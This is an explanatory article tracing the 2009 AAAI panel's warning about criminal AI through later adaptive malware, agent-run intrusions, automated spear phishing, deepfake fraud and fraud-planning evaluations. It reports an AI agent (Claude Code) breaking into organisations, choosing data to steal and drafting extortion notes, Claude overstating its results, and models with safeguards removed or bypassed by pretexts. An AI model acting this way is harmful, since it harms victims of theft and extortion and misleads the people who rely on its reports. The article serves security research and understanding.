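# The 2009 AAAI panel's warning about criminal use of AI, and what followed

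## What did the 2009 panel warn about?

In 2008 and 2009, the 25 researchers on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures considered how advances in artificial intelligence (AI) might affect society. They were generally optimistic about AI and sceptical of predictions that machines would escape human control. They saw people's misuse of AI as a nearer danger. In August 2009 the panel's two chairs warned that malicious software might one day learn and reason about its victims, and they urged researchers to work on defences before anyone had evidence of such a crime.

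Malware, or malicious software, is software written to harm a computer's owner. A virus or worm is malware that copies itself. Identity theft means using another person's details, voice or accounts to pass as that person for gain. Neither crime needs AI. Language models and AI agents, two more recent technologies that the panel's chairs did not mention, have changed what criminals can do. A language model is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text and then writes prose and computer code on request; those of 2009 were far cruder. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line or a web browser.

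### The panel and its report

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research commissioned the study as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's oldest scientific society, and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. Two other members, Grosz and Stone, later wrote in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* (2018) that Horvitz intended a largely internal reflection on the field. He asked the panel to consider AI's likely successes, the social, ethical and legal problems these might raise, steps researchers could take early, and policies for autonomous systems. Crime was not on that list, nor is it mentioned in the longer description of the study on AAAI's website, which is mostly about "human-level" machines and the loss of control over them. The panelists seem to have raised criminal use on their own.

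The panel's members talked by email and telephone for several months, and nineteen of them met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Molecular biologists had met there in 1975, when a moratorium had halted some of their experiments, to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA. In the interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) welcomed the symbolism but played down the parallel. The biologists had faced a sudden new power to modify genes, whereas AI had advanced fairly steadily, at a pace its own researchers found somewhat disappointing.

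On 15 July the two chairs and six panelists presented highlights in Pasadena at IJCAI, a major international AI conference. The programme entry, IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), lists a one-hour session. The interim report followed in August.

No final report seems to have appeared. In August 2009 Horvitz and Selman wrote that the panel had "not yet" issued one. Horvitz and Selman (2012), *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs*, the version published three years later in a book about the singularity, contains the same sentence. AAAI's page on the study has only the chairs' report and the slides from Pasadena. The available account of the panel's warning is therefore two people's summary of what 25 had discussed. The chairs wrote of a "shared sense" among the panelists, but no vote or signed statement shows how widely the others shared it.

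The warning came from the one of the panel's three subgroups that dealt with the near future. AAAI lists this subgroup as "Potentially Disruptive Advances: Nature and Timing", chaired by Milind Tambe of the University of Southern California. Horvitz and Selman report its findings under the heading "Subgroup on Shorter-Term Challenges". Slides by Grosz (2015), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, show that these are the same group, since they list Tambe beside the title "Potential Disruptive Advances Over the Short-term". The panel's chairs never specified how many years "shorter-term" covered.

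### A near danger and a remote one

A separate subgroup, led by David McAllester of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, considered fears familiar from science fiction. The main one was an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves, and their successors do the same. AAAI traced this idea to the statistician I. J. Good. Horvitz and Selman reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and any large-scale loss of control. The subgroup wanted AI researchers to explain to the public why such outcomes were unlikely, and to return attention to problems that people could act on soon.

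Criminal use was a problem of that nearer kind. Somebody with bad intentions would need only AI that was somewhat better at learning and reasoning, not a machine as intelligent as a person. The computer scientist Itamar Arel, in a reply written for the 2012 book, also worried about malicious exploitation and asked whether anyone could keep the technology from "adversarial entities", but Arel was writing about human-level AI, after a breakthrough that had not yet come.

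McAllester, whose subgroup was responsible for the long-term questions, did not share the general scepticism. He thought that computers could surpass human thinking within a couple of decades and would certainly do so eventually. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported this view in *The Singularity* (2009), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Although the panel called for early research into AI crime, its general mood was calm. Selman recalled in later slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, a feeling that AI called for careful study but "no high urgency for immediate action", and added that many researchers had changed their minds five years on.

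### The passage on malevolent use

The warning is five sentences long. It is the last of the subgroup's topics, after privacy, cooperation between people and machines, and systems that can explain their reasoning.

Horvitz and Selman began by naming "people, organizations, and hostile governments" as those who might misuse AI. The word "criminal" appears only at the end of the passage and has to cover all three, so the forecast includes a government's hackers as well as a gang of thieves.

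They then wrote, "To our knowledge, such efforts have not yet occurred". The panel consisted of AI researchers, and the chairs mention no consultation with police forces or companies that track malware. The sentence is therefore good evidence that these researchers had not heard of a case, but weaker evidence that none had occurred.

The chairs thought it was "not difficult to imagine" how future malware, viruses and worms "might leverage richer learning and reasoning" and draw on a growing number of channels of information about people. This forecast combines two trends, the improvement of AI methods and the spread of personal information across more services and devices, which would give a learning program something to learn from. Elsewhere in the report, the chairs noted that toolkits were making sophisticated AI methods available to developers well outside the research community. They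 did not connect this trend to crime, but criminals would presumably get hold of the toolkits in the same way as everyone else.

The fourth element describes what an attack might look like. AI methods might one day carry out "relatively deep and long-term learning and reasoning about individuals and organizations", and then take "costly actions in a sophisticated and potentially secretive manner". The system would first study how a person or a company behaves, and only afterwards steal or do damage. Such an attack would be tailored to its victim, and it would be harder to notice because its actions would fit the victim's habits. The quoted sentence refers to "AI methods" rather than malware, so the studying could also take place on the attacker's own computers, using information from elsewhere, without infecting any machine.

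Last came the advice, which was to be vigilant and to invest in "proactive research". Horvitz and Selman named four areas:

- security in general;
- cryptography, the use of codes to keep data secret and to prove who sent a message;
- user modelling, in which a system infers a person's goals, preferences and habits from what that person does;
- intrusion detection, which looks for signs that somebody has broken into a computer or a network.

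User modelling stands out because the panel also feared that attackers would use it. The chairs did not explain how it would help defenders. They may have meant that a system with a good model of its owner can notice when somebody else is acting in the owner's name. They wrote that the work should begin "in advance of evidence of such criminal efforts".

The passage gives no date or probability. "Might", "one day" and "not difficult to imagine" commit the panel to very little, and a forecast with no deadline is hard to prove wrong. Horvitz and Selman also did not mention impersonation, identity theft or synthetic speech. The panel's ethics subgroup did discuss machines that display convincing emotion, but it treated them as a psychological and ethical problem and did not suggest that swindlers might use them.

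Later accounts of the warning are more vivid and include details absent from the panel's interim report. Horvitz (2014), in *One-Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, a memo for the long-running Stanford study that grew out of the panel, summarized the warning as one about "criminal AI". Horvitz then described a scenario in which malware follows people across services and devices, runs experiments to improve its skills, and carries out stealthy financial attacks. The experiments and the financial attacks were new in the 2014 memo. In the same year, another panelist, Thomas Dietterich, discussed the risks of AI with the charity evaluator GiveWell. The notes by GiveWell (2014) list AI-enabled crime as an important short-term risk and mention intelligent malware that "mutates over time", which is also absent from the interim report. These documents show that the concern outlasted the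 meeting and that at least one member besides the chairs took it seriously.

### The smartphone virus and the press

The public learned of the idea of automated impersonation through journalists. The study drew a lot of attention in the summer of 2009, and the list of coverage in AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* includes "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man" (*New York Times*, 25 July) and "Smart machines: What's the worst that could happen?" (*New Scientist*, 27 July). Both headlines focus more on the machines than on the people who might misuse them. Fortnow, who knew several of the panelists, thought the front-page *Times* article read a bit like bad science fiction.

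A few days later, *Scientists Fear a Revolt by Killer Robots* (Arlidge, 2009), on the website of the London *Times*, described the criminal scenario in detail. It described two kinds of mobile phone virus. One copies the phone owner's voice so that thieves can pose as the owner in a call or get past a security system that relies on speech. Such synthetic speech is now called a voice clone. The other silently watches text messages, email, voice, diary and bank details, then uses what it has gathered to impersonate the owner online, "with little or no external guidance from the thieves".

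This second virus fits the interim report well. It uses channels of information about a person, studies the person quietly for a time and then secretly does something damaging. Arlidge's version adds that the program acts by passing as the victim, and that it runs mostly on its own once the thieves release it. That is a stronger claim than any Horvitz and Selman put in writing.

Arlidge also presented the crime as already happening. According to the article, speakers told the conference that new AI viruses "are helping criminals to steal people's identities", and that criminals were already working on the voice-copying kind. The interim report contradicts this. The chairs' statement deserves more trust, since they ran the meeting and were writing about their own knowledge, while Arlidge names no virus, no victim and no speaker who made the claim. Arlidge also called Asilomar a "secret meeting"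 about limiting research, yet in the report Horvitz and Selman proposed no limits and asked for more research on almost every topic they raised. Most likely, somebody at the briefing or in an interview gave the smartphone virus as an example of what might come, and the article presented that possibility as fact.

### Three claims to test

The report and the press coverage together contain three claims that later events can confirm or contradict. The claims differ in their source and in what would count as evidence for or against them.

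*Malware will learn and adapt.* This forecast comes directly from the interim report, except for the word "adapt", which makes it easier to check. Adaptive malware changes its behaviour according to what it finds on the machine it has infected. The learning has to happen in the program, or in an AI system that the program consults while it runs. If a criminal asks a language model to write an ordinary virus, that virus may be no more able to learn than one written by hand. Such cases support the general worry about malevolent use, but they don't settle the specific forecast about malware.

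*Impersonation will be automated.* This claim comes mainly from the press, and it has several parts that could be automated at different times. An impersonator has to gather information about the victim, produce a convincing imitation in text or sound, and keep up the deception while other people respond. A voice clone automates only the imitation if a human fraudster still chooses the target and does the talking. The smartphone virus of 2009 did all of it with hardly any help, which sets a high standard for meeting the claim. But the claim doesn't require a virus on a phone, and a fraud that works from public photographs and recordings would also meet it.

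The chairs advised researchers to study criminal uses of AI before there was evidence of them. Unlike a forecast, this advice cannot turn out true or false, but we can ask whether researchers began studying AI-enabled crime before criminals began committing it, and whether starting early made any difference to the victims. The chairs did not discuss one risk of this approach. To study a crime that nobody has yet committed, researchers must imagine it in some detail and perhaps build a working demonstration, which criminals could also use if it were published.

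## Has malicious software learned to adapt?

Some malware now gets instructions from a language model, much as the panel's chairs imagined in 2009. Investigators have found this technique mostly in demonstrations and unfinished programs, and seldom in attacks on real victims. A bigger change came in 2025 and 2026 from AI agents that attackers run on their own computers. These agents adapt as they break into a network, even if they use no new malware.

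### Adaptation by fixed rules

When the panel met in February 2009, security companies were struggling with Conficker, a worm that had infected millions of Windows computers since November 2008. Conficker could enter a machine through a flaw in Windows, by guessing weak passwords, or from a USB stick. It disabled security software, and every day it computed a new list of web addresses where its authors might have left instructions. Defenders began registering those addresses first, and the authors responded with a version that generated 50,000 of them a day. Conficker adjusted to its surroundings, but only by rules its authors had written, and people had to replace any rule that stopped working.

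Polymorphic viruses, which date from about 1990, scramble their code differently in each copy, so a scanner looking for a known pattern misses them. Each virus still does the same things on every machine and keeps no record of which versions escaped detection.

By 2009, malware could already respond to what it found. The panel's chairs were imagining malware with "richer learning and reasoning", which would let it do things its programmers had not specified.

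IBM researchers took a step towards adaptive malware in August 2018 with DeepLocker, a working demonstration that was not built for criminal use. They hid a known piece of ransomware (malware that locks or steals data to extort payment) inside a video-conferencing program. A neural network, which learns to recognise patterns from examples, checked the webcam image and released the ransomware only when it recognised one particular face. An analyst who took the program apart could not easily tell whom it targeted or what it would do. DeepLocker matched the "secretive" part of the 2009 warning, and it singled out one person. But the researchers had trained the network beforehand, so it learned nothing on the victim's computer. No criminal use of the method is publicly known.

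### Malware written with AI's help

Since language models became widely available in late 2022, criminals have used them to write malware, to guide malware while it runs, and to run agents that carry out much of an attack. News reports often call all three uses "AI-powered", but only the last two let an attack adapt.

An August 2025 threat report by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes a case of the simplest kind. A seller in Britain built ransomware with Claude's help and offered it on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200. The seller apparently lacked the skill to write the harder parts alone. AI had enabled more people to make ransomware, but the ransomware itself worked in the conventional way.

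### Malware that consults a model

Run-time use means that malware consults an AI model while it operates. The best-known early example, PromptLock, was a research project rather than a crime. The security company ESET announced it in August 2025 and described it as the first known AI-driven ransomware. ESET had found the program on a website where people upload suspicious files for checking. Researchers at New York University then recognised it as their own proof of concept, "Ransomware 3.0", which they had uploaded while testing it.

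The prototype does show what malware could do with a model at run time. *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models* (Hortea, Romano and colleagues, 2026) explains that the prototype starts out as only instructions in ordinary language, which a model turns into code during the attack. The code differs each time, so a scanner has no fixed pattern to look for. The researchers used open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, including by removing the safeguards meant to stop a model from helping with crime.

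Google's threat analysts described several real programs of this kind in November 2025. One, PROMPTFLUX, prompted Google's model Gemini to rewrite its code so that antivirus software would not recognise it. Google judged it to be still in development and unable to break into a network. Hackers linked to Russian military intelligence had already used another, PROMPTSTEAL, against Ukraine, a clear instance of the misuse by governments that the chairs had feared. It queried a hosted model for commands to collect information and documents. But it sent the same requests from every machine, so it was not adapting to its targets even though it used a model at run time, and the hackers could have written the commands in advance.

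PromptSpy, Android malware that ESET described in February 2026, did adapt, and of all the known programs it comes closest to the smartphone virus in the 2009 press reports. Menus and layouts differ between phones, so a script that presses the right buttons on one may fail on another. PromptSpy instead sends Gemini a description of the screen, Gemini replies with the next place to tap, and the malware taps there. This repeats until the malicious app is hard to close. According to SecurityWeek's *PromptSpy Android Malware Abuses Gemini AI at Runtime for Persistence*, the program saves earlier requests and replies so that the model can plan over several steps.

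PromptSpy uses AI for nothing else. Its spying functions are conventional. It records the screen, captures the PIN and lets its operators control the phone remotely. Unlike the virus in Arlidge's newspaper article, PromptSpy leaves watching and stealing to a human operator. It keeps a record of a sequence of taps but does not build a profile of the phone's owner. Help Net Security's *PromptSpy* notes that its developers also hard-coded the request and the choice of model.

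It's also unclear whether PromptSpy ever had a victim. ESET found a website that seemed designed to deliver it to people in Argentina, and the program apparently posed as a bank's app, which suggests a plan to make money. But ESET had seen no infections in data from its own products, and thought the program might be only a proof of concept. ESET doesn't see every phone, so it could have missed a small campaign, but probably not a large one.

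A more ambitious program, CLOSEDQUORUM, came to light in September 2026. *The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026) describes it as Windows malware designed to steal passwords and cryptocurrency, found by analysts at Talos, Cisco's security research group. Malware of this sort normally waits for orders from a person or from a server the attacker controls. CLOSEDQUORUM instead has as many as four commercial models (DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini) vote on what to do, and carries out the action with the most votes.

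The models choose from a short list of actions that the developer wrote, so they have less freedom than the voting might suggest. The evidence of criminal intent is stronger than for PromptSpy, because Fetterman connected the developer to forum posts about trading stolen payment cards. But the evidence of use is no stronger, since the public version lacked working account keys for the models, and the analysts never saw the whole system run and could not confirm that anybody had deployed it.

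### The weakness of a borrowed brain

Malware that relies on a hosted model must send its requests over the internet to the company that runs the model, usually with a key tied to an account. The company can cancel the key or change its safeguards so that the model refuses the request. Every copy of the malware that depends on that key or request then immediately loses the functions the model provided, including copies that defenders have not found. PromptSpy is especially exposed because its operators cannot alter the request or switch models without issuing a new version.

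CLOSEDQUORUM's design reduces this risk. TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* points out that the program can keep running if one of its AI services drops out. To cut off all of them, defenders would need several companies, in more than one country, to act.

Attackers could also avoid the providers by running an open-weight model on their own server. No AI company could switch it off, though defenders could still block or seize the server, as they have done with the control servers of older malware. Putting the model inside the malware would remove the need to connect to that server, but the models in "Ransomware 3.0" need server-class hardware and are far too large to hide on an ordinary victim's machine. Hortea and colleagues therefore tested seven much smaller models on tasks that malware might perform after a break-in. Some did well,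 but the researchers concluded that even these need too much computing power for widespread use in today's malware. They expect that obstacle to shrink as small models improve, but for now the malware that adapts best still depends on a model running outside the victim's machine.

### Attacks run by agents

An attacker's agent works from outside the victim's computer, so the attacker does not need to fit a model inside that computer. The agent tries something, reads the result and tries something else.

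Anthropic documented an early criminal case in its August 2025 report. An attacker used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threaten to publish it. The victims included hospitals, emergency services and government bodies. Claude helped the attacker break in and decide which data to take. It also went through the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and drafted the ransom notes. Some demands exceeded $500,000.

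This comes close to the attack the chairs described, which did not have to involve malware. The "long-term" part of their description fits less well, since the agent studied each victim for one quick theft. Anthropic's account is strong evidence of the agent's role, because the company could see from its own records what Claude had done. It is weaker evidence of what happened to the victims afterwards and how many paid.

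In November 2025 Anthropic reported a second campaign, by hackers it linked to the Chinese state. They had used Claude Code to try to break into about thirty organisations, and it did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. A few of the attempts succeeded. Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work, so people had to check its results.

By the autumn of 2026, attackers had AI tools built for breaking into networks. ARTEX is an open-source system in which a language model directs a penetration test, an attempt to break into a network to find its weaknesses. Testers do this with the owner's permission, but the software cannot guarantee that they have it. On 13 November, the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) issued an alert about ARTEX, which Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reproduces. Criminals and other attackers had used the system since at least August. Some gained administrator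 access less than three hours after choosing a target, and the FBI warned that people with little technical skill could attack several organisations at once. Attacks on South Korean financial institutions exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. Another campaign, against customers of a backup service, led to attempted logins to accounts at more than 2,250 further organisations, though the alert does not give the number that succeeded.

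The developer withdrew ARTEX from the code-sharing site GitHub in October, but it had already spread, and copies and a commercial version remained available. By early November, researchers had counted over 1,600 ARTEX control panels open to the internet. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a later count of 8,427 over almost six months, most of them first seen after the withdrawal. Both counts include legitimate testers, so neither shows how many criminals used ARTEX.

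On 5 December the FBI widened its warning to agent-run attacks in general. Its *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) calls AI "super intelligence". The term does not mean that the tools are smarter than people. A presidential order requires it, according to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026). Investigators can recognise an agent partly by how fast it makes decisions, how quickly it changes a failed request, and how it uses newly found passwords. Such agents adapt in a practical sense, and no author has to foresee each obstacle. People still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, according to ThreatRoundup.

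Arghire (2026), in *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations*, reported that at least three groups had used Cairn, a different open-source platform, to keep access to networks and to steal money. Cisco Talos has a research toolkit also called CAIRN, which appears to be unrelated. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said in early December that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. Microsoft's annual Digital Defense Report lists automated ransomware attacks among the changes AI is bringing, according to Geller (2026), in *Defending against AI-fueled cyberattacks requires focus on identity, data governance, Microsoft says*. The company also warned that AI was making attacks faster and advanced techniques easier. Microsoft's judgement about a trend is weaker evidence than the South Korean thefts, where investigators could connect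 a particular tool to particular losses.

The public evidence remains thin in places. The FBI's December notice names no victims and gives no number of incidents. Not every computer failure in this period should count as an AI attack, either. A string of outages hit Microsoft services, American banks and air travel just as the November alert appeared, but Stanton (2026), in *What is ARTEX?*, found no evidence connecting the outages to the tool.

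### How common are AI-assisted attacks?

Two widely repeated figures suggest that AI plays a part in most ransomware attacks. Neither is good evidence of that.

The first came from a 2025 working paper by researchers at MIT Sloan, a business school, and Safe Security, a company that sells risk-management software. They attributed 80.83 per cent of some 2,800 ransomware incidents to groups that used AI. Security Boulevard's *Artificial Intelligence Used in 80% of Ransomware Attacks* (2025) restated this as adversaries having used AI in 80.8 per cent of 2,811 cases, but a group that has used AI has not necessarily used it in every attack. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont wrote that the paper labelled almost every major ransomware group an AI user without evidence, and that it included Emotet, a malware operation from before the language-model era. Marcus Hutchins, known for stopping the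 WannaCry ransomware outbreak in 2017, also criticised the paper, and MIT withdrew it.

The second figure, 84 per cent, appeared in October 2026. It comes from a survey for Semperis, which sells protection for the systems that manage a company's user accounts. *Ransomware pressure now reaches employees’ homes and families* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a sample of 1,200 IT and security professionals, all from organisations that had suffered at least one successful ransomware attack. The survey therefore provides no information about attacks that failed.

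Semperis' *Ransomware Risk Report* describes the 84 per cent as attacks that "weaponized AI in some way", which could include a phishing message (a deceptive message meant to obtain money, passwords or access) polished with a chatbot. Forty per cent of respondents reported an AI-based attack, and 44 per cent said that attackers had exploited their organisation's own AI systems. These add up to exactly 84, so the 84 per cent may simply combine them. If it does, more than half of it consists of attacks that exploited the victim's own AI, whether or not the attackers used any themselves. The CBS News headline, *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*, does not distinguish between the two.

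Victims also have difficulty telling whether an attack involved AI. They sometimes have direct evidence, such as malware that contains a request to a model, or the traces of a tool like ARTEX. More often they have a well-written email and a fast break-in, which a competent human could also produce. Bitdefender's *More Organizations Now Reporting AI-Powered Cyberattacks* measures belief, since its survey question was about attacks "that you believe involved AI". The share answering yes ranged from 52 per cent in France to 74 per cent in the United States. The gap could reflect real differences in attacks, or just as easily how much people in each country had heard about AI.

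Proofpoint, an email security company, surveyed 953 security professionals in March and April 2026. Among those whose organisations had suffered a ransomware attack, 65 per cent said that AI had made it more effective. But Palmer (2026), *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness*, reports the view of Proofpoint's strategist, Ryan Kalember, that AI "hasn't fundamentally changed ransomware", though it has improved the phishing and password theft that come before it. Securin, another security company, studied thousands of confirmed victims of 117 ransomware groups. Manufacturing Business Technology's *Ransomware Report Finds AI Accelerating, Not Replacing Human-Led Attacks* reports that in 2025, before ARTEX existed, Securin found that AI let more people take part in attacks and work faster, with humans still in charge.

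Research at the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre draws on archived posts from underground forums rather than victims' guesses. It has found a great deal of talk about AI but much less sign that AI has transformed what forum members do. These members have less reason than a security company to exaggerate the threat, but they are not a fair sample of attackers, since the most capable gangs and government hackers have little reason to discuss their methods there.

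On 3 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged it "highly likely" that financially motivated hackers would use AI-powered malware against the country's power stations, airports and hospitals by 2028. The 2009 panel made no dated forecast. Poireault (2026), in *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*, also reports that the agency's head, Richard Horne, thinks AI has not led to new ways to attack. Horne blames weaknesses that organisations have tolerated for too long, such as old systems and postponed upgrades, which attackers can now find and exploit on a far larger scale.

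If Horne is right, criminals have had little need for the kind of malware described in the 2009 warning, which learns about its victim over time. Studying one victim for months makes sense if that victim is hard to rob, but when thousands of organisations have left a known flaw unfixed, an agent that tries them all in an afternoon will probably earn more.

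## Has identity theft been automated?

Software can now do much of the work of impersonating someone, including looking up a victim, writing a convincing message and copying a voice or a face. But in the best-documented frauds, people still chose the target, planned the deception and moved the money. A few months before the panel's report came out, researchers in France showed that part of the job did not need AI.

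### Copied profiles

In April 2009, *All Your Contacts Are Belong to Us* (Bilge, Strufe and colleagues) described iCloner, a program that automated identity theft on social networks. It copied a real user's name and photograph into a new account and sent friend requests to that user's friends. Anyone who accepted gave the false account access to personal details that Facebook, by default, showed only to friends.

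The researchers cloned the profiles of five Facebook users, with their consent, and sent friend requests to 705 of their friends from both the clones and five invented profiles. Each clone had an acceptance rate above 60 per cent, and one reached about 90 per cent. The invented profiles mostly stayed below 30 per cent. In a second test, iCloner copied the profiles of five people from XING, a business network popular in German-speaking countries, to LinkedIn, where they had no account. It found 78 of their contacts there, and 44 accepted. This kind of clone is harder to notice because the victim has no real profile on the same site.

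The conditions favoured the attack because the real owners knew about the experiment and did not warn their friends. Four people wrote to an owner to say that something seemed wrong, but most of those who became suspicious had already accepted the request.

iCloner followed fixed rules. To decide whether two profiles belonged to the same person, for instance, it gave points for a matching school, employer or city. It could not hold a conversation. The chairs' statement that criminal uses of AI had "not yet occurred" is compatible with the experiment, which was neither a crime nor much of an advance in AI. But a criminal of 2009 could already have automated the first step of an impersonation, and what remained for AI was mostly the talking.

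### Phishing tailored by machine

A phishing message sent to thousands of people has to be vague. Spear phishing, which is tailored to one person, works better, but it used to require a person to research each target and write each message. In 2016, Seymour and Tully's *Weaponizing data science for social engineering* presented a program that did both on Twitter. It picked promising users, found the topics they posted about, had a neural network write each of them a post with a link, and sent it at an hour when the target was usually active.

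In tests on 90 users, the program succeeded between 30 and 66 per cent of the time. Seymour and Tully had no comparison group of their own, and Twitter made the task easier because posts were short and readers tolerated broken English. An earlier program that wrote whole emails received only two replies to 41 messages.

Language models made it easy to write fluent emails. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) tested emails written by GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, on 112 people. Up to 44 per cent of recipients clicked, compared with up to 79 per cent for emails that people had written using psychological rules.

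The group behind that trial then automated the whole process. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, built a tool that searched the web for a person, compiled a profile, and wrote and sent an email based on it. The profiles were accurate and useful in 88 per cent of cases. They divided 101 participants among four kinds of email:

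| Email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Fully automated | 54% |
| Automated, with human corrections | 56% |

With about 25 people in each group, the margin of error on the 54 per cent is roughly 20 points either way. The comparison was also uneven, because the experts wrote one email for their whole group while the tool wrote a different one for each person. Participants had signed up for a study and expected "targeted marketing emails", so they had some reason to open them. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), reports the same trial with the same click rates.

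In a much larger test, described in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (2026), Czybik, Kouam and colleagues sent emails to 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training. Given only an email address, their system collected public web pages, summarised them and wrote a message. Of the 3,310 people sent one of these tailored emails, 10.0 per cent clicked, compared with about 4 per cent for generic emails, whether written by a person or a model. A security researcher who spent seven minutes on each target did far better, with 24 clicks from 99 delivered emails.

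The AI's phishing worked as well as the experts' in one trial and much less well in the other. Heiding and colleagues used strong commercial models, while Czybik and colleagues ran smaller ones on their own hardware, as a cautious criminal might. The university had warned its staff to expect a phishing exercise, which probably lowered all the rates.

Tailoring may account for only part of the gap between 10 and 4 per cent, because most of the generic emails went to staff with no public information online. Among staff who did have public information, click rates for generic emails ranged from 3.3 to 7.6 per cent, depending on the email and on how much the system had found.

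The cost matters more to a criminal. Each tailored email cost about three cents and took 45 seconds, so a 10 per cent success rate could pay very well. Neither trial measured how many of the people who clicked would have gone on to give away a password or send money.

### Borrowed voices and faces

Voice-cloning software learns the sound of a person's speech from recordings. It can then read typed text aloud in that voice, or change a fraudster's own speech as he talks, though the second method still needs a human speaker.

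The first widely reported case dates from March 2019. The head of a British energy firm took a call from someone who sounded like his boss, the chief executive of the German parent company. The caller asked him to send €220,000 to a Hungarian supplier within the hour, and he did. The fraudsters called again to say that the parent company had reimbursed the money, and a third time to ask for another payment. He refused because the reimbursement had not arrived and the third call came from an Austrian number.

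The *Wall Street Journal* published this account, which came from the firm's insurer, Euler Hermes, in August 2019. The victim had recognised his boss's slight German accent and the melody of his voice. No recording is publicly known, so the caller could have been a talented human mimic. If the insurer was right, AI provided the voice, but people still had to find out who could authorise a payment and whom he would obey, invent the supplier, and move the money through Hungary and Mexico.

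In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, received a message, apparently from the chief financial officer, about a secret transaction. The employee suspected phishing until a video call in which the chief financial officer and several colleagues seemed to take part. All of them were deepfakes, with AI-generated images and voices. The employee sent HK$200 million (about $25.6 million) to five bank accounts in 15 transfers.

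Hong Kong police believed that the fraudsters had prepared the videos in advance from public footage. The false colleagues barely interacted with the employee beyond asking for a self-introduction and giving orders before they ended the call. The fraudsters then sent further instructions by other means. The AI-generated video only had to look right for a few minutes, with no need to respond live, because people had designed the meeting so that nobody would ask a question.

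The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) describes applicants who seem to use false voices in online job interviews, generally to gain access to a company's network rather than to get money immediately. A cough that did not match the video exposed some of them.

### Can a chatbot plan a fraud?

People did the planning in both of these cases. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has examined whether language models could help with planning too. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) covers romance scams, impersonation of chief executives, and identity theft. For each crime, the researchers wrote sequences of twelve requests, which ran from planning through contact with the victim to avoiding detection. Police and policy experts checked that the scenarios were realistic. Some sequences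 were openly criminal, and others asked for the same things under an innocent pretext, such as preparing a security talk.

The researchers ran 20,088 evaluations on fourteen models: five versions of Anthropic's Claude, two of OpenAI's o4-mini, two of xAI's Grok, four models from the French company Mistral and one of Meta's Llama models. Another model graded every answer from 1 (a refusal) to 6. It gave 88.5 per cent of answers a 1 or 2 for how directly a criminal could use them, meaning they were refusals or generic information. Only 5.6 per cent scored 4 or more, meaning they were ready to use.

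Two of the fourteen models were open-weight models, one from Meta and one from Mistral, that other people had altered to remove their safeguards. Their share of ready-to-use answers was 22.5 per cent. The altered Llama was small even by the standards of 2025, so its lack of safeguards mattered more than its ability. Giving an innocent pretext also raised every model's score, though usually not to a dangerous level.

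These results are reassuring, but only about a narrow question. All fourteen models date from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers tried only simple ways around the safeguards. They also relied on experts to judge what a person could find through a search engine, instead of making a direct comparison.

AI can also help criminals without telling them anything new. An experienced romance scammer already knows what to say but can say it to only so many people at once, and a model can write more of the messages. According to the FBI, investment fraudsters use AI to produce thousands of conversations, each a little different. Mai and colleagues tested only text, so their study did not cover voice clones or deepfakes. They cite a trial in which AI-written phishing emails deceived 11 per cent of older volunteers, which suggests that ordinary models can help a fraudster who asks for a message rather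 than a plan.

### How much fraud involves AI?

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) counted AI-related complaints for the first time in 2025. It recorded 22,364, with losses of $893 million. These made up about 2.2 per cent of its 1,008,597 complaints and 4.3 per cent of the $20.877 billion in total losses. The average loss was about $39,900 for AI-related complaints and $20,700 overall.

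It would be easy to conclude that AI makes a fraud twice as costly. But the types of crime differ. Investment fraud, where losses are large with or without AI, makes up about 71 per cent of the AI-related losses and 41 per cent of all losses. Dividing the FBI's losses by its complaints for each type gives a more mixed result:

| Type of crime | Average loss, all complaints | Average loss, complaints mentioning AI |
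|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $118,500 | $145,100 |
| Business email compromise | $123,000 | $224,100 |
| Romance and similar frauds | $40,100 | $30,400 |
| Identity theft | $5,900 | $3,600 |

The gap shrinks to about a fifth for investment fraud and reverses for romance fraud and identity theft. The figure for business email compromise (fraud in which criminals pose as an executive or supplier to redirect a company's payments) rests on only 135 AI-related complaints, so a few big thefts could account for it. Even where the gap remains, AI need not be the cause, since fraudsters may put more effort, including better technology, into victims who have more to lose.

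The FBI labels a complaint "AI Related" if it mentions AI, so the count depends on what victims write. Victims who never realised that a voice or letter was synthetic will not mention it, and good imitations are the most likely to go unnoticed. The count can also be too high, since a complaint about a bogus "AI trading" scheme would qualify even if the swindlers used no AI.

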